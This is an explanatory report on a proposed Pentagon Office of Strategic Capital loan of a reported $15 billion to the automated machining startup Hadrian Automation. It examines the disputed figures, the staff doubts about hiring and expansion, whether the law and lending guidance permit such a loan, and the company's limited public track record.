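# Pentagon staff doubts about a proposed $15 billion loan to Hadrian Automation

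## Hadrian, the Pentagon's lending office and the proposed loan

Hadrian Automation, based in Torrance, California, makes precision metal parts for rockets, satellites, drones and naval vessels in factories where software and robots do much of the work. In November 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the Pentagon was considering lending it $15 billion. Faturechi and Davis (2026) wrote in *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr.* that the loan would be among the largest in US government history and almost twice the company's value. The money would pay for a dozen new factories. The Pentagon disputes the $15 billion figure, and nobody has approved the loan. In internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Pentagon employees had already questioned whether Hadrian could expand and hire fast enough.

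Donald Trump Jr. became a partner in the venture capital firm 1789 Capital after his father won the 2024 election. The firm invested in Hadrian in 2025 and again in 2026. It calls its holding a "minority stake" and has not disclosed the size.

The lender would be the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC), a Pentagon office that lends to companies it considers important to national security. (The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War. Official releases may carry either.)

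### One metal part, from order to inspection

Chris Power, an Australian who had worked in online retail and in scheduling software for shift workers, founded Hadrian in November 2020, according to the company profile *Hadrian* (Rudansky, Harrison and Senthil, 2025). Other accounts give 2021, so the company is about six years old at most.

Power first planned to buy existing machine shops, the small firms that cut metal parts to order, and in 2019 he set up a private equity firm to do it. Rudansky and colleagues report that about 90% of American machine shops have fewer than 20 employees, no single firm holds more than 1% of the market, and the average operator is 63. An aerospace part typically takes eight to twelve weeks to arrive, and 40% of orders come late or with quality problems. After visiting many of these shops, Power decided he could not fix them from the inside. A shop may own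 forty different machines, each running its own code, and software that has to work with all of them becomes hopelessly complicated. "You cannot automate manufacturing unless you simultaneously standardize the hardware," he told interviewers. So he built new factories around a standard set of machines.

A customer, such as a satellite maker that needs an aluminum bracket, sends Hadrian a drawing and a CAD file, a digital model of the part's shape. Hadrian's software reviews both and produces a price, a delivery time and a recommendation on whether to take the order. This step still involved people in February 2024, when four manufacturing engineers were using the software to review customers' files.

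The next step is programming, which turns a part's design into G-code, a list of instructions that move the cutting tool along a path at a given speed. The right instructions depend on which cutters the shop has and how its machines behave. This is Power's main argument for owning the factory as well as the software, because a company that only sells software to other shops never sees enough of that data.

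A worker then fixes a block of metal in place and starts the machine, which cuts the bracket under computer control. According to Power, machines set up this way keep running overnight after the staff leave. Finally, the factory inspects the bracket by measuring it against the drawing, which gives a permitted margin of error for each dimension. A part outside the margin cannot ship as it is.

Hadrian calls the software behind this Opus. In *The Future of American Production*, a page on its website, the company describes Opus as an AI-powered platform that interprets older designs and automates manufacturing and inspection. It also says Opus lets it train a new factory technician in 30 days or less. Power aims to automate 70% to 80% of the factory and use simple on-screen workflows to guide people through the rest. He estimates that automating everything "would take a decade." Hadrian's factories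 therefore still need workers, but the company can recruit them from outside the trade. The training time is Hadrian's own figure, as is its claim that customers can make their products ten times faster.

Customers can order parts from Hadrian, reserve a group of machines that Hadrian runs in its own building or theirs, or have it design and operate an entire factory. *What We Build*, another page on Hadrian's site, also lists a purchasing service that manages outside suppliers for customers. The proposed loan is for whole factories. A good record of cutting parts on time would be some evidence that Hadrian can fill a dozen factories with work, but much weaker evidence that it can get them built.

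### Why the Pentagon lends money

The Pentagon usually gets equipment by buying it, which works well when a supplier already has a factory. When manufacturing capacity is short, another order mostly lengthens the wait. A young company will struggle to finance a plant based on orders it only hopes to win, because banks like to see years of steady revenue and venture investors want a stake in the company. ProPublica reports that the wars in Ukraine and Iran have left the US military severely short of certain munitions, but that it is unclear whether the Hadrian plan is meant to address those shortages.

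The Biden administration announced OSC on December 1, 2022 to work on this gap. The Congressional Research Service, in *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026), quotes the founding press release on technologies that need long-term financing to get from the laboratory to full-scale production. Congress wrote the office into law in 2023 and let it run a pilot program of loans, loan guarantees (promises to repay a private lender if the borrower cannot) and technical assistance. The program is limited to dual-use technology, which has both military and commercial uses, and this restriction matters for a company like Hadrian. Dewey (2026) explains in *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan to Hadrian* that government credit is a much cheaper way to pay for factories than venture capital, so the Pentagon lends first and hopes that private money and large contracts follow.

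A loan differs from a contract, a grant or a share purchase in what the government can expect in return. Suppose a company needs $100 million for a factory. If the Pentagon signs a $100 million contract, it pays for goods and can expect to receive them. If it makes a grant, the company owes nothing back as long as it keeps to the grant's terms. If it buys shares, it owns part of the company, and the value of its stake rises or falls with the company's fortunes. If it lends the money, the company must repay it with interest even if the factory never finds customers, and the government loses money only if the company fails to pay.

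That makes lending look cheap, because the loan is supposed to be repaid. But if Hadrian became enormously valuable, a plain loan would earn the government only interest, and the shareholders would keep the rest. If Hadrian failed, the government could lose a large part of what it had lent. Some in Congress have wanted OSC to be able to buy shares as well, and a House version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill would have allowed it. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still treated this as a question for Congress to decide.

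The loan to Hadrian would make it harder to separate government lending from government buying. Former defense officials told ProPublica that the government would presumably award contracts to the factories it had financed, and that Hadrian could then use the contract money to repay the loan.

OSC's first direct loans, for equipment and factory expansion, were between $10 million and $150 million each and came from a $984 million fund. By the time that round closed in February 2025, more than 200 applicants had asked for a total of $8.9 billion. Later that year, Congress set aside $1.5 billion to cover the expected cost to taxpayers of up to $200 billion in loans and other assistance. Half of that assistance was for critical minerals and related industries, and half was for other technologies listed in the law.

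The deals grew quickly after that. In November 2025 the office announced a $620 million loan to Vulcan Elements, a maker of rare-earth magnets in which 1789 Capital had also invested. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited press reports that it was the largest loan OSC had ever awarded. Larger loans followed. Dewey lists $820 million for the drone company Performance Drone Works and $1.5 billion, the largest on the list, for Wolfspeed, which makes semiconductor components.

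The reported figure for Hadrian is ten times the Wolfspeed deal, a hundred times the largest loan on offer in the first round, and well above the $8.9 billion that all first-round applicants requested together. The comparison with Wolfspeed covers only announced deals. According to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026), a news summary from the hedge fund site HedgeCo, the Pentagon indicated that it had agreed to other multibillion-dollar deals but had not yet made them public.

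### From application to payment

After a company applies for an OSC loan, staff review the company and the project. Congress requires the office's director to weigh how far the investment would serve the national security or economic interests of the United States, whether government support would speed up the result, and whether the investment is creditworthy. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites ProPublica's reporting that this vetting usually takes months but that staff got the Vulcan loan through it in weeks.

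If the review goes well, OSC can announce a conditional commitment, which is an agreement to lend if the borrower first meets stated conditions. This announcement tends to make headlines, and readers can easily mistake it for the loan itself. On November 4, 2026, the office announced a $150 million conditional commitment to LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit by radar. The official release, which Newsroom America carried as *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan With LeoLabs* (2026), describes what the financing "would" do. Other investors are matching the loan dollar for dollar, for a total of $300 million. If Hadrian had to match its loan in the same way at the reported figure, it would need another $15 billion, about eleven times what it raised from investors in August.

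The last two stages follow the usual pattern of large loans. Once the borrower has met the conditions, the two sides sign a final agreement that sets the interest, the repayment dates and the lender's rights if something goes wrong. The lender pays out money only after signing. On construction projects it commonly pays in installments as the work advances, so it can stop if the first factory goes badly.

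Hadrian was near the beginning of this process. A Pentagon spokesperson told ProPublica that the talks were in the "early stages," and *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an administration official who called the proposal "extremely early stage." The documents record staff concerns, so staff had begun to examine the company, but OSC had announced no conditional commitment. A lender loses least by finding problems at this stage, because it has paid out nothing and can still shrink the loan, split it into parts, attach conditions or decline it. The early stage also limits what outsiders can conclude, because the terms that would protect taxpayers may not exist yet.

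### August to December 2026

- **August 6.** Hadrian announces that it has raised $1.37 billion from investors. The round values the company at $7.87 billion, according to a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *Manufacturing company Hadrian valued at US$7.87 billion in latest funding round* (2026).
- **November 20.** The Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, announces an audit of how the department makes awards, loans among them, and of its controls against improper influence. ProPublica has not yet published its article.
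- **November 24.** ProPublica reports the proposed loan. On the same day Representative Jamie Raskin, the likely next chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, publishes a letter asking Hadrian and other companies for records of their communications with 1789 Capital.
- **November 30.** The trade publication Defense One reprints the ProPublica article as *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan*. The summary under the headline still begins "If approved."
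- **December 5.** Neither the Pentagon nor Hadrian has publicly announced an approval, a rejection or a conditional commitment.

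## What the documents record and what the Pentagon disputes

Almost everything the public knows about the proposed loan comes from one article, which Faturechi and Davis published on the evening of November 24. Other outlets retold it within a day, but their versions add little evidence because they all rest on the same reporting, and some exaggerate. Erfan (2026), for example, is titled *Pentagon Weighs a $15 BILLION Loan to Trump Family Company*, but 1789 Capital's minority stake does not make Hadrian a Trump family company.

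The Pentagon, a White House official and Hadrian have each given an account of the talks, and all three treat them as real. They disagree with ProPublica about how much money was under discussion and who would receive it.

Faturechi and Davis cite "interviews and records" for their central claim that the Pentagon is considering lending Hadrian $15 billion. The number may therefore come from a Pentagon document, an interview, or both, and it would help to know which now that the Pentagon disputes it. A document is good evidence of what somebody wrote on a certain day, but it may be an old draft. A person can warn a reporter that a draft is out of date, but may also misremember the number or have a reason to exaggerate it.

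Other claims have a narrower basis:

| Claim | Who it comes from |
|---|---|
| The loan would fund a dozen factories, built with partner companies | Pentagon documents |
| The factories could shift to commercial work | One Pentagon document |
| Hadrian might not expand and hire quickly enough | Pentagon staff, in the documents |
| Hadrian has a "largely untested track record" | The reporters |
| The loan would be almost twice Hadrian's value | The reporters, using the August valuation |
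| The deal could conflict with guidance on protecting taxpayers' money | Former defense officials |
| The talks are early, and the deal is not for $15 billion | A Pentagon spokesperson |
| Hadrian brought the proposal to the Pentagon | An unnamed White House official |
| The loan was meant for a consortium of manufacturers | Hadrian |

The published accounts do not name the Pentagon spokesperson either, but a spokesperson speaks for the department, which has to stand by the answer. The White House could more easily disown a remark from an unnamed official.

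### A dozen factories with unnamed partners

*Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm* (Kimmins, 2026) summarizes the plan more fully than most accounts. According to the documents, Hadrian would build the dozen "automated factories" with other defense companies, and potentially commercial ones, to increase production of munitions, drones and other equipment. The quotation marks around "automated factories" suggest that the phrase comes from the documents. Power plans to automate only part of the work, so the phrase should not be taken to mean factories without workers.

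Dewey lists the products as munitions, submarine components and other "chokepoints" in defense manufacturing, and does not attribute that list to the documents. Both versions include munitions, but only Dewey's mentions submarine components, while the other mentions drones. A lender would want the list settled early, because a plant that cuts small drone parts needs different machines, inspection equipment and customers from one that makes large submarine components. "Munitions" could mean metal cases that Hadrian machines for another company to fill and assemble, which is close to what it does now, or finished weapons, which would be a new business involving explosives. Neither summary makes clear which is planned.

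Neither Kimmins nor Dewey names a partner, and "partnership" could describe almost any arrangement. A partner might put up part of the money, provide a site, supply trained workers, or promise to buy parts once the factory opens. A promise to buy would help Hadrian repay a loan but would not help get the factory built on time. Trained workers would help with the problem that Pentagon staff raised.

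One document adds that the factories could shift to commercial work, according to Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup could ink massive $15 billion Pentagon* (2026). That possibility does not mean they would have commercial customers when they open. The difference is relevant to whether OSC may lend the money, because Congress has barred it from financing purely military projects.

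### What staff doubted

The staff concerns were about whether Hadrian could expand and hire quickly enough. The HedgeCo summary, *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation*, attributes them to the documents, and Raw Story describes them in nearly the same terms. The subject of the concerns is therefore fairly clear, but it is very unclear how strong they were, because both outlets paraphrase ProPublica and neither quotes what the staff wrote.

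Both summaries include the word "quickly," which suggests that the staff were worried about the timetable. Hadrian might be capable of running a dozen factories in fifteen years and still be unable to open them by the dates in its plan. Delays are serious for a borrower because a company usually plans to repay a factory loan from the factory's sales. If the building is a year late, or is ready but half the workers are missing, the company owes the debt without the sales it planned to repay it from. Hiring early to avoid a shortage means paying people before they have a factory to work in.

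Hadrian was already planning to nearly triple its workforce. At the time of the August funding round, Power told reporters that the company would grow from 700 workers to 2,000 over the next year, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. Factories paid for by the proposed loan would presumably need even more workers.

"Raised concerns" and "questioned" are mild terms that don't show how serious the staff's doubts were. Reviewers of a large loan are supposed to write down what could go wrong, and a file with no doubts would be more alarming than one with several. "Pentagon staff raised concerns" would fairly describe either an employee who wrote that hiring was a risk and that OSC should therefore release the money one factory at a time, or one who wrote that the plan was hopeless.

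It would also help to know who these employees were, since both summaries refer to Pentagon staff, a broader group than OSC's staff. A loan officer might have compared Hadrian's growth plan with those of other borrowers. A manufacturing specialist might have known how long it takes to get a new plant approved to make a particular missile part. Either could be right about hiring, but because they would draw on different knowledge, a careful lender would want to hear from both.

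### The "untested" track record

Faturechi and Davis use the phrase "largely untested track record" in the second paragraph of their article without attributing it to a document or an official. Readers could easily take it as the view of Pentagon staff, but the published accounts do not support that. The HedgeCo summary and Raw Story, which both pass on the staff concerns, mention only growth and hiring.

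Either criticism could be true without the other. Running a good factory and opening many at once are different skills, so a company with years of excellent work could still fail to go from a handful of factories to more than a dozen, while one with a thin record could find hiring easy. If staff had recorded doubts about Hadrian's past work, that would be evidence from people who may have seen its delivery and quality figures. The reporters' phrase is a judgment that outsiders can check against Hadrian's contracts and deliveries, and its weight should depend on the result.

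The warnings from former officials are also separate from the staff concerns. Former Defense Department officials told ProPublica that the loan's size and structure might conflict with long-standing guidance on protecting taxpayers' money. Another former official, whom Raw Story describes as familiar with the lending office, complained that some senior leaders seemed to want the office to be "a pot of money for deals that exceed its mandate." The same person warned that a loan this large could damage the office's credibility with the incoming Congress. These objections are to the government's own actions, and would apply even if Hadrian could hire everyone it needed by next summer. Former officials can speak more freely than current staff, but they may not have seen the current proposal.

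### A disputed number with no replacement

The Pentagon spokesperson disputed that the deal was for $15 billion. According to Kimmins, the spokesperson also said the size under discussion was not extraordinary, because the department has unannounced multibillion-dollar deals. Kimmins, Raw Story and HedgeCo report no other figure from the Pentagon.

Without an alternative figure, the Pentagon's denial is hard to interpret. The actual amount might be much smaller, or it might be $14 billion. The $15 billion might be the cost of the whole program, with private investors or partner companies paying part of it, or a ceiling that nobody expects to reach. HedgeCo writes "as much as $15 billion," which would fit a ceiling, but Faturechi and Davis write only "$15 billion," so HedgeCo may have added "as much as" out of caution. It is also possible that nobody has settled on an amount, in which case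 the Pentagon could truthfully dispute any figure a reporter put to it.

The spokesperson's choice of comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the actual amount of the Hadrian loan is above $1.5 billion. If it were not, the spokesperson could most easily have shown that the loan was ordinary by citing the $1.5 billion Wolfspeed deal, which was already public. Instead, the spokesperson cited larger deals that nobody outside can look up.

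Much of ProPublica's point would hold even if the loan were smaller than reported. Any loan over $7.87 billion would exceed Hadrian's valuation, so that comparison would fail only if the reported $15 billion were at least nearly double the true figure. A $5 billion loan would be less than two thirds of the company's valuation but still more than three times the Wolfspeed deal. The loan would look like a typical large one from this office only at around $1.5 billion, a tenth of the reported figure.

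If the unannounced deals are big enough, they could weaken the claim that Hadrian's loan would be ten times anything OSC has done. The term "multibillion-dollar" is little help in judging their size, since it covers both $2 billion and $15 billion. Even if OSC had secretly agreed to several $15 billion loans, the loan to Hadrian, a young company, would be less unusual for the office but no less risky.

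The staff concerns depend much less on the dollar figure than the headlines do. Opening and staffing a dozen factories is about equally hard whether the government lends $15 billion or lends $8 billion and private investors supply the rest. A smaller loan would answer the concerns only if it meant fewer factories or a slower schedule. The Pentagon disputed the amount, but published accounts of its reply don't show it disputing the dozen factories or the doubts about hiring.

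The spokesperson also denied that investors or political connections influence the department's funding decisions. 1789 Capital and Trump Jr.'s lawyer, Alan Garten, issued their own denials.

### Early talks, at Hadrian's request

The Pentagon called the talks early, which does not contradict ProPublica's main claim that the department was "considering" a loan. It does limit what the documents can prove, because staff may have been reacting to a first proposal that Hadrian has since changed, perhaps in response to their concerns. If so, those concerns are evidence about an old plan. The proposal still specified a number of factories, types of product and a role for partners, which is enough detail for an experienced person to ask where the workers would come from.

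According to Raw Story, a White House official said that Hadrian had approached the Pentagon with the proposal. That statement responds to the suspicion that someone in the administration went looking for a way to help the company, but it doesn't cover who became involved later.

The official's remark also suggests one way both accounts of the money could be true. If Hadrian made the proposal, the $15 billion could be the amount it requested. Pentagon employees would then have recorded that figure in their documents, and ProPublica would have reported it accurately, but the department could still say it was not discussing a deal of that size. Nobody has publicly confirmed this explanation. If it is correct, the dozen factories and the schedule were Hadrian's hopes, and the staff concerns were the Pentagon's first response to them.

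### Hadrian's consortium

Raw Story's November 25 summary noted that Hadrian had not responded to ProPublica. Faisal reported on November 27 that Hadrian said the article had mischaracterized the talks, and that the proposed loan contemplated a consortium of manufacturers across American industry rather than a single company. The Intellectualist (2026), a newsletter, gave a similar but less precise account on November 28, saying the discussions "concern a broader industrial partnership." Neither Faisal nor The Intellectualist quotes Hadrian's statement directly.

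ProPublica updated its article on the evening of November 26, between the Raw Story summary and Faisal's report. The timing would fit adding a late reply from the company. Faturechi and Davis did not change the headline or opening paragraphs, including the $15 billion figure and the phrase "largely untested track record."

The difference between the two paraphrases matters because a partnership and a consortium of borrowers can leave Hadrian with very different debts, even if the loan is $15 billion and five companies are involved in either case.

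- **Hadrian borrows all of it and pays the other four for their work.** Hadrian owes $15 billion, almost twice its valuation, and the partners owe the government nothing. ProPublica's description is right in every way that matters to a lender.
- **The five companies borrow $3 billion each.** Hadrian owes about 38% of its valuation, and if it fails, the other four loans are unaffected. In this case Hadrian has a strong complaint about the headline.
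- **The five set up a new company, and the new company borrows.** The government can then claim the factories and whatever the new company earns. It can pursue Hadrian and the others only if they have guaranteed the debt.

Hadrian's reported statement seems closest to the second or third arrangement, but "consortium" could also describe the first, since often one member signs the contract and the others work under it. Hadrian would need to clarify who would sign the loan agreement and who would have to pay if the factories made no money.

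The statement also conflicts with the documents less than it first appears to. ProPublica had already reported that Hadrian would build the factories with other defense companies and perhaps commercial ones, so both sides agree that other manufacturers would take part. They disagree mainly about whether Hadrian would be the only borrower or one of several.

The consortium could ease the staff's concerns. Established manufacturers already have managers, machinists and recruiters, so if they ran most of the dozen factories, Hadrian would need to recruit far fewer people. But the documents also mention the partners. If the employees who doubted Hadrian saw the same version of the plan, they knew that other companies would be involved and were still not sure that Hadrian could grow fast enough.

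## Whether the law permits the loan

Section 149 of Title 10 of the US Code limits who OSC can lend to and for what purposes. Hadrian would probably meet most of these conditions. The hardest to meet is the ban on financing things that have only military uses. Separate federal guidance on how agencies should lend may be even harder to satisfy, but breaking it would not in itself break the law.

### Borrower, technology and purpose

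Eligible borrowers include corporations and joint ventures, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hadrian would qualify on its own, and so would a new company it set up with other manufacturers. The dispute about a consortium therefore affects who would owe the money but hardly affects eligibility.

The technology must fall into one of 34 categories that Congress listed, such as quantum sensing, space launch and advanced manufacturing. Automated machining clearly counts as advanced manufacturing. That category describes a way of making things, so a factory could qualify whether it makes satellite brackets or missile cases.

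The money must go toward the development of dual-use technology that the Pentagon needs. OSC has read "development" to include factories. It offered its first direct loans for building, expanding or modernizing commercial facilities and equipment in the United States. Hadrian's plan looks like the same kind of project on a far larger scale. If the same limits applied, Hadrian could spend the loan on buildings and machines but would have to pay its new workers from other funds. That could worsen the hiring problem that Pentagon staff raised.

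OSC clearly has the power to lend, but it may not have the power to buy shares. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the Pentagon's investment plans, finds no clear authority in the statute for taking stakes in companies. The administration has taken them anyway, and *‘This pushes the boundaries’* (Mueller, 2026) reports on a legal opinion that set out the administration's rationale for stakes in more than half a dozen companies. The legal doubt would be a problem for the Hadrian deal only if the Pentagon asked for shares, or the right to buy them, alongside the loan.

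OSC's authority to run the lending program expires on October 1, 2028. That leaves enough time to sign a loan, but perhaps not enough to lend for three factories, see how they perform and then negotiate a second loan for the other nine.

### How large one loan can be

OSC set its published loan size limits itself, and it has changed them quickly. Its first direct loans could not exceed $150 million. David Lorch, the office's director, later told a panel that it was "focused on making loans, principally between $1 billion and $5 billion per loan," according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*. The reported $15 billion for Hadrian is three times the top of that range. But "principally" allows exceptions, and a director who set the range can presumably go beyond it.

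Congress limited total assistance for covered technologies outside critical minerals to $100 billion. A $15 billion loan would use 15% of that.

The statute also gives the director a good deal of freedom on credit quality, because it requires the director to weigh a borrower's creditworthiness but does not forbid lending to borrowers who lack it. A director could find Hadrian's finances weak, decide that the military need outweighs the risk, and still have followed the procedure.

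### The ban on purely military uses

Accounts of the ban differ on what must have a civilian use. Raw Story describes a ban on financing *projects* with only military uses, while Dewey describes one on loans to *companies* with solely military applications. The Office of Strategic Capital itself applies the test to the technology. Its August 2026 *Notice of Funding Opportunity* restricts the money to "a technology that does not solely have defense applications." That notice is for investment funds that lend to critical-minerals businesses, so its terms do not bind Hadrian, but it is a good guide to how the office words the rule.

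The choice of noun could decide the case. Suppose Hadrian builds a plant that makes nothing but missile cases:

- **If the test applies to the technology**, the plant passes, because the same software and machines could cut parts for airliners.
- **If it applies to the project**, the plant fails, at least until it takes on other work.
- **If it applies to the company**, the answer depends on Hadrian's other customers. TechFinitive's *Hadrian raises $1.37bn to accelerate automated US factories* names Lockheed Martin, RTX and Anduril. RTX makes airliner engines as well as missiles, so some of Hadrian's work for it could be civilian. But Faisal describes the federal government as effectively Hadrian's only major customer.

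The technology reading favors Hadrian and is closest to OSC's own words. But almost every weapons factory uses some machine, material or program that a civilian firm could also use, so under this reading the ban would exclude very little, and it is hard to see why Congress would have written it.

On a stricter reading of the law, the products matter a great deal. Drones are the easiest case because farmers, surveyors and film crews also buy them, and military and civilian models can use very similar motors and cameras.

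The legal case for the loan is harder to make for submarine parts. In March the Navy chose Hadrian to mass-produce components in Alabama for its Virginia-class attack submarines and Columbia-class ballistic-missile submarines. No commercial customer needs parts made for these submarines, but a plant that can machine large valves and fittings for the Navy might also make them for cargo ships or power stations.

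Whether Hadrian would only machine munitions cases or make finished weapons is unanswered, and the difference matters legally. General-purpose equipment for cutting cases could later make other parts, but the special buildings and safety equipment for handling explosives have very little civilian use.

### Factories that could switch to commercial work

One possible answer, given in a Pentagon document, is that the factories could shift to commercial work. Almost any machine shop could do that in theory, but a lender would want to know whether these factories realistically would.

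The first check is the equipment, because a plant with standard machines, as Hadrian's factories have, can change products much more easily than one with a line dedicated to a single missile. The plan would also need to allow time and money for the change, since an aircraft maker will not accept parts from a new supplier until it has inspected the factory and tested samples.

Civilian orders would be better evidence than equipment. Even a small signed order from a commercial satellite company would show that a buyer outside the military wants the parts at Hadrian's price. OSC could go further and write a commercial target into the loan agreement. For instance, it could require civilian customers to provide a fifth of sales by the fifth year, and withhold money for further factories if Hadrian misses that target. OSC would also have to make sure the factories had spare capacity, because if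 the Pentagon is short of munitions and wants everything the plants can make, Hadrian will have no room for other customers and little reason to look for them.

The ban is a legal hurdle, but it is also useful to a lender. Dewey explains that the dual-use requirement is meant to keep borrowers from relying too heavily on government contracts. If the Pentagon halved its orders, a plant that already sells a third of its output to civilian customers would lose a third of its sales, while a plant that sells only to the military would lose half and have to start looking for civilian customers while its loan payments were due. A single sentence about a possible switch to civilian customers might satisfy a lawyer, but it would not protect the military-only plant from that loss.

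OSC's recent loan commitments to drone companies suggest that it reads the requirement generously. It has made conditional commitments of $450 million to Neros and up to $820 million to Performance Drone Works. The larger loan is for mass-producing components, with a focus on propulsion, power and control, and vision systems, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Makes Potential $820 Million Loan Commitment To Drone Company*. Those parts have obvious civilian uses even if the finished drones mostly go to soldiers. OSC could treat Hadrian the same way by describing the project as automated machining and leaving out the munitions.

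That would be consistent with what the office has been doing, but past practice would not make it lawful. Dewey writes that loans to companies with little commercial applicability have expanded dramatically in Trump's second term, and mentions the congressional ban in the same sentence. Outsiders may also struggle to learn how OSC justified each decision. The office must report to the armed services committees every year on its lending, but the Congressional Research Service notes that nobody has to make the information public.

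### Federal guidance on safe lending

The government has general rules to prevent bad loans, including loans that OSC has the power to make. The long-standing guidance that former defense officials mentioned to Faturechi and Davis was probably Circular A-129, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies that lend money.

The 2013 version of the circular sets lending standards much like those in a bank's lending manual. The agency should check that an applicant can repay and has a history of paying its debts. Borrowers should put some of their own money into whatever the loan pays for, so that they lose something if it fails. The loan should be smaller than the value of the collateral (the property the lender can take if the borrower stops paying) and should fall due before that property wears out.

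The Hadrian proposal would have the most trouble meeting the rule about the borrower's own money. If the $15 billion loan covered 80% of the cost, the factories would cost $18.75 billion and somebody else would have to supply the remaining $3.75 billion. Hadrian has raised about $2 billion from investors in total, according to TechFinitive, and has presumably spent some of it. Partner companies could make up the difference.

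OSC's August notice set a stricter ratio for funds, which can borrow at most $1.25 for every dollar of their own equity. It also caps each loan at $1 billion. At the same ratio, Hadrian would need $12 billion of equity to borrow $15 billion, about six times what it has raised. The comparison is imperfect because a fund spreads its money over many companies, but that should, if anything, make a fund the safer borrower.

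The collateral would be the factories and their machines. Standard machine tools have a secondhand market, but a lender that seized a dozen factories would be trying to sell thousands of machines at once, probably after military orders had fallen and other defense suppliers were also cutting back. Buildings designed for explosives would be even harder to sell. The collateral could therefore be worth much less than the loan, even if it seemed to cover the full amount at signing.

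Hadrian is at most six years old, so it has had little time to show that it repays large debts. To judge its creditworthiness, OSC would have to rely on forecasts of its sales, which would depend heavily on what the Pentagon itself decides to buy.

The former officials objected to this dependence, which none of the usual lending rules fully addresses. A bank that lends to a factory does not normally buy most of what the factory makes. The Intellectualist summarizes their worry as a conflict of interest in contracting, because the Pentagon would have a financial stake in Hadrian's success and might have to judge its bids against those of competitors. Accepting a rival's cheaper bid could then cost the government more overall, if losing the contract left Hadrian unable to repay the loan.

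OSC's August notice excludes sectors that the federal government has solely or predominantly financed. If OSC applied that condition to Hadrian, precision machining would easily qualify, because thousands of small private shops do the work. Munitions would be more doubtful, because the Army owns several of the country's main ammunition plants.

The Pentagon could make the loan without following the circular exactly, because the budget office wrote it and can agree to exceptions. Only Congress, however, can change the ban on purely military uses. An exception this large would be a serious decision, and somebody should have to explain it in writing.

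### Who has to approve it

The decision belongs to OSC, and its director would have to sign off, according to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation*. The director, Lorch, is a political appointee who used to work at the private equity firm Cerberus, as Erfan notes. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, co-founded Cerberus and is in charge of overhauling OSC, according to press reports that the Cato Institute cites. The director's signature is legally required, but it is a weak independent check because his superiors want OSC to lend far more than it used to.

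OSC has also changed how it finds borrowers. Under the Biden administration, companies applied through an open process and the office vetted each one methodically, which people involved admitted was slow. One former OSC official told ProPublica, "We're not going to wait for people to apply to us." Seeking out companies makes sense if the Pentagon knows which parts it is short of. But a privately negotiated deal gives outsiders much less to check a loan against than an open competition, which has published terms.

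A former official complained that senior leaders treat the office as a "pot of money" for deals beyond its mandate. The Pentagon denies that political connections affect its funding decisions, but even if true, that doesn't answer the complaint. To answer it, the Pentagon would have to explain what civilian use the dozen factories would have and how much of their own money Hadrian and its partners would put in.

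## Checking Hadrian's track record

Hadrian sells parts to defense and space companies and says they often place larger orders afterwards. There is much less public evidence that it can make good parts in large numbers. Faturechi and Davis call its track record "largely untested," which is right about mass production but understates the record of a company that has had paying customers since 2023.

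### What a reviewer would ask for

A reviewer would probably start with revenue, because it shows that customers pay for what the company makes. But revenue is weak evidence of how well a factory runs, so the reviewer would also ask how many parts Hadrian has delivered, how many failed inspection, how many arrived on time, and which contracts it has finished.

The failure rate matters especially for a company that sells itself on speed. Suppose one shop cuts 1,000 brackets a week and scraps 300, while a slower shop cuts 800 and scraps 40. The slower shop ships 760 brackets and the faster one only 700. The faster shop has also paid for the metal and machine time that went into 300 useless parts.

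Much of the public information comes from interviews with Power in the trade publication Breaking Defense, chiefly *How startup Hadrian plans to take over the defense manufacturing world* (2024) and *Manufacturing startup Hadrian to expand to Arizona* (2025).

| A reviewer would ask for | What Power's interviews and other coverage give |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3 million for 2023, and a claim that 2024 met a forecast of ten times that |
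| Parts delivered | Kinds of program (missiles, fighter jets, spacecraft, ships), but no count |
| Rejection rate | No figure in the interviews |
| On-time delivery | No figure in the interviews, only a claim to be ten times faster than competitors |
| Completed contracts | Contracts of three to seven years, but no example of a finished one |

Hadrian lacks finished contracts mostly because the company is young. Forbes reported in August 2024 that it had launched commercially only the year before. A three-year contract from 2023 would be ending about now, and a seven-year one would last until 2030.

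Hadrian's claims about speed and cost don't fill the other gaps. A supplier can be ten times faster than its competitors and still miss the date it promised. Hadrian also says it makes parts at half its competitors' cost, and that automation keeps its machines running four times as long as usual with a tenth of the labor. If those numbers hold across a whole factory, Hadrian should be very profitable. But a well-funded startup can also keep prices low by selling parts at a loss, so a reviewer would want to see what Hadrian spends to make a part as well as what it charges.

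OSC can ask for all of this in private and may already have some of it. Outsiders have to rely on what Hadrian and its customers choose to reveal.

### $3 million, $30 million and the missing years

Some online accounts put Hadrian's 2024 revenue at $3 million, and others give $30 million as its last reported revenue. Both misreport figures that date from August 2024.

Hadrian's $3 million in revenue was for 2023. Breaking Defense wrote in August 2024 that Hadrian had booked that amount "last year," so mistaking the article's date for the year of the revenue would give 2024. Forbes gave the same figure for 2023, and the 2025 Breaking Defense article explicitly gives the year as 2023.

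The $30 million was a forecast. Forbes reported that Power expected revenue to rise tenfold in 2024, to at least that amount. In July 2025 he declined to tell Breaking Defense the actual number but said it had met the company's projections. The best estimate for 2024 revenue is therefore about $30 million, based entirely on Power's statements.

He also said that 2025 revenue would "aggressively grow," though not at the 2024 rate. Hadrian does not appear to have given a dollar figure for 2025 or 2026. The latest actual result with a dollar figure is therefore the $3 million from 2023, which is now about three years old. The reported loan amount, $15 billion, is 500 times even the $30 million.

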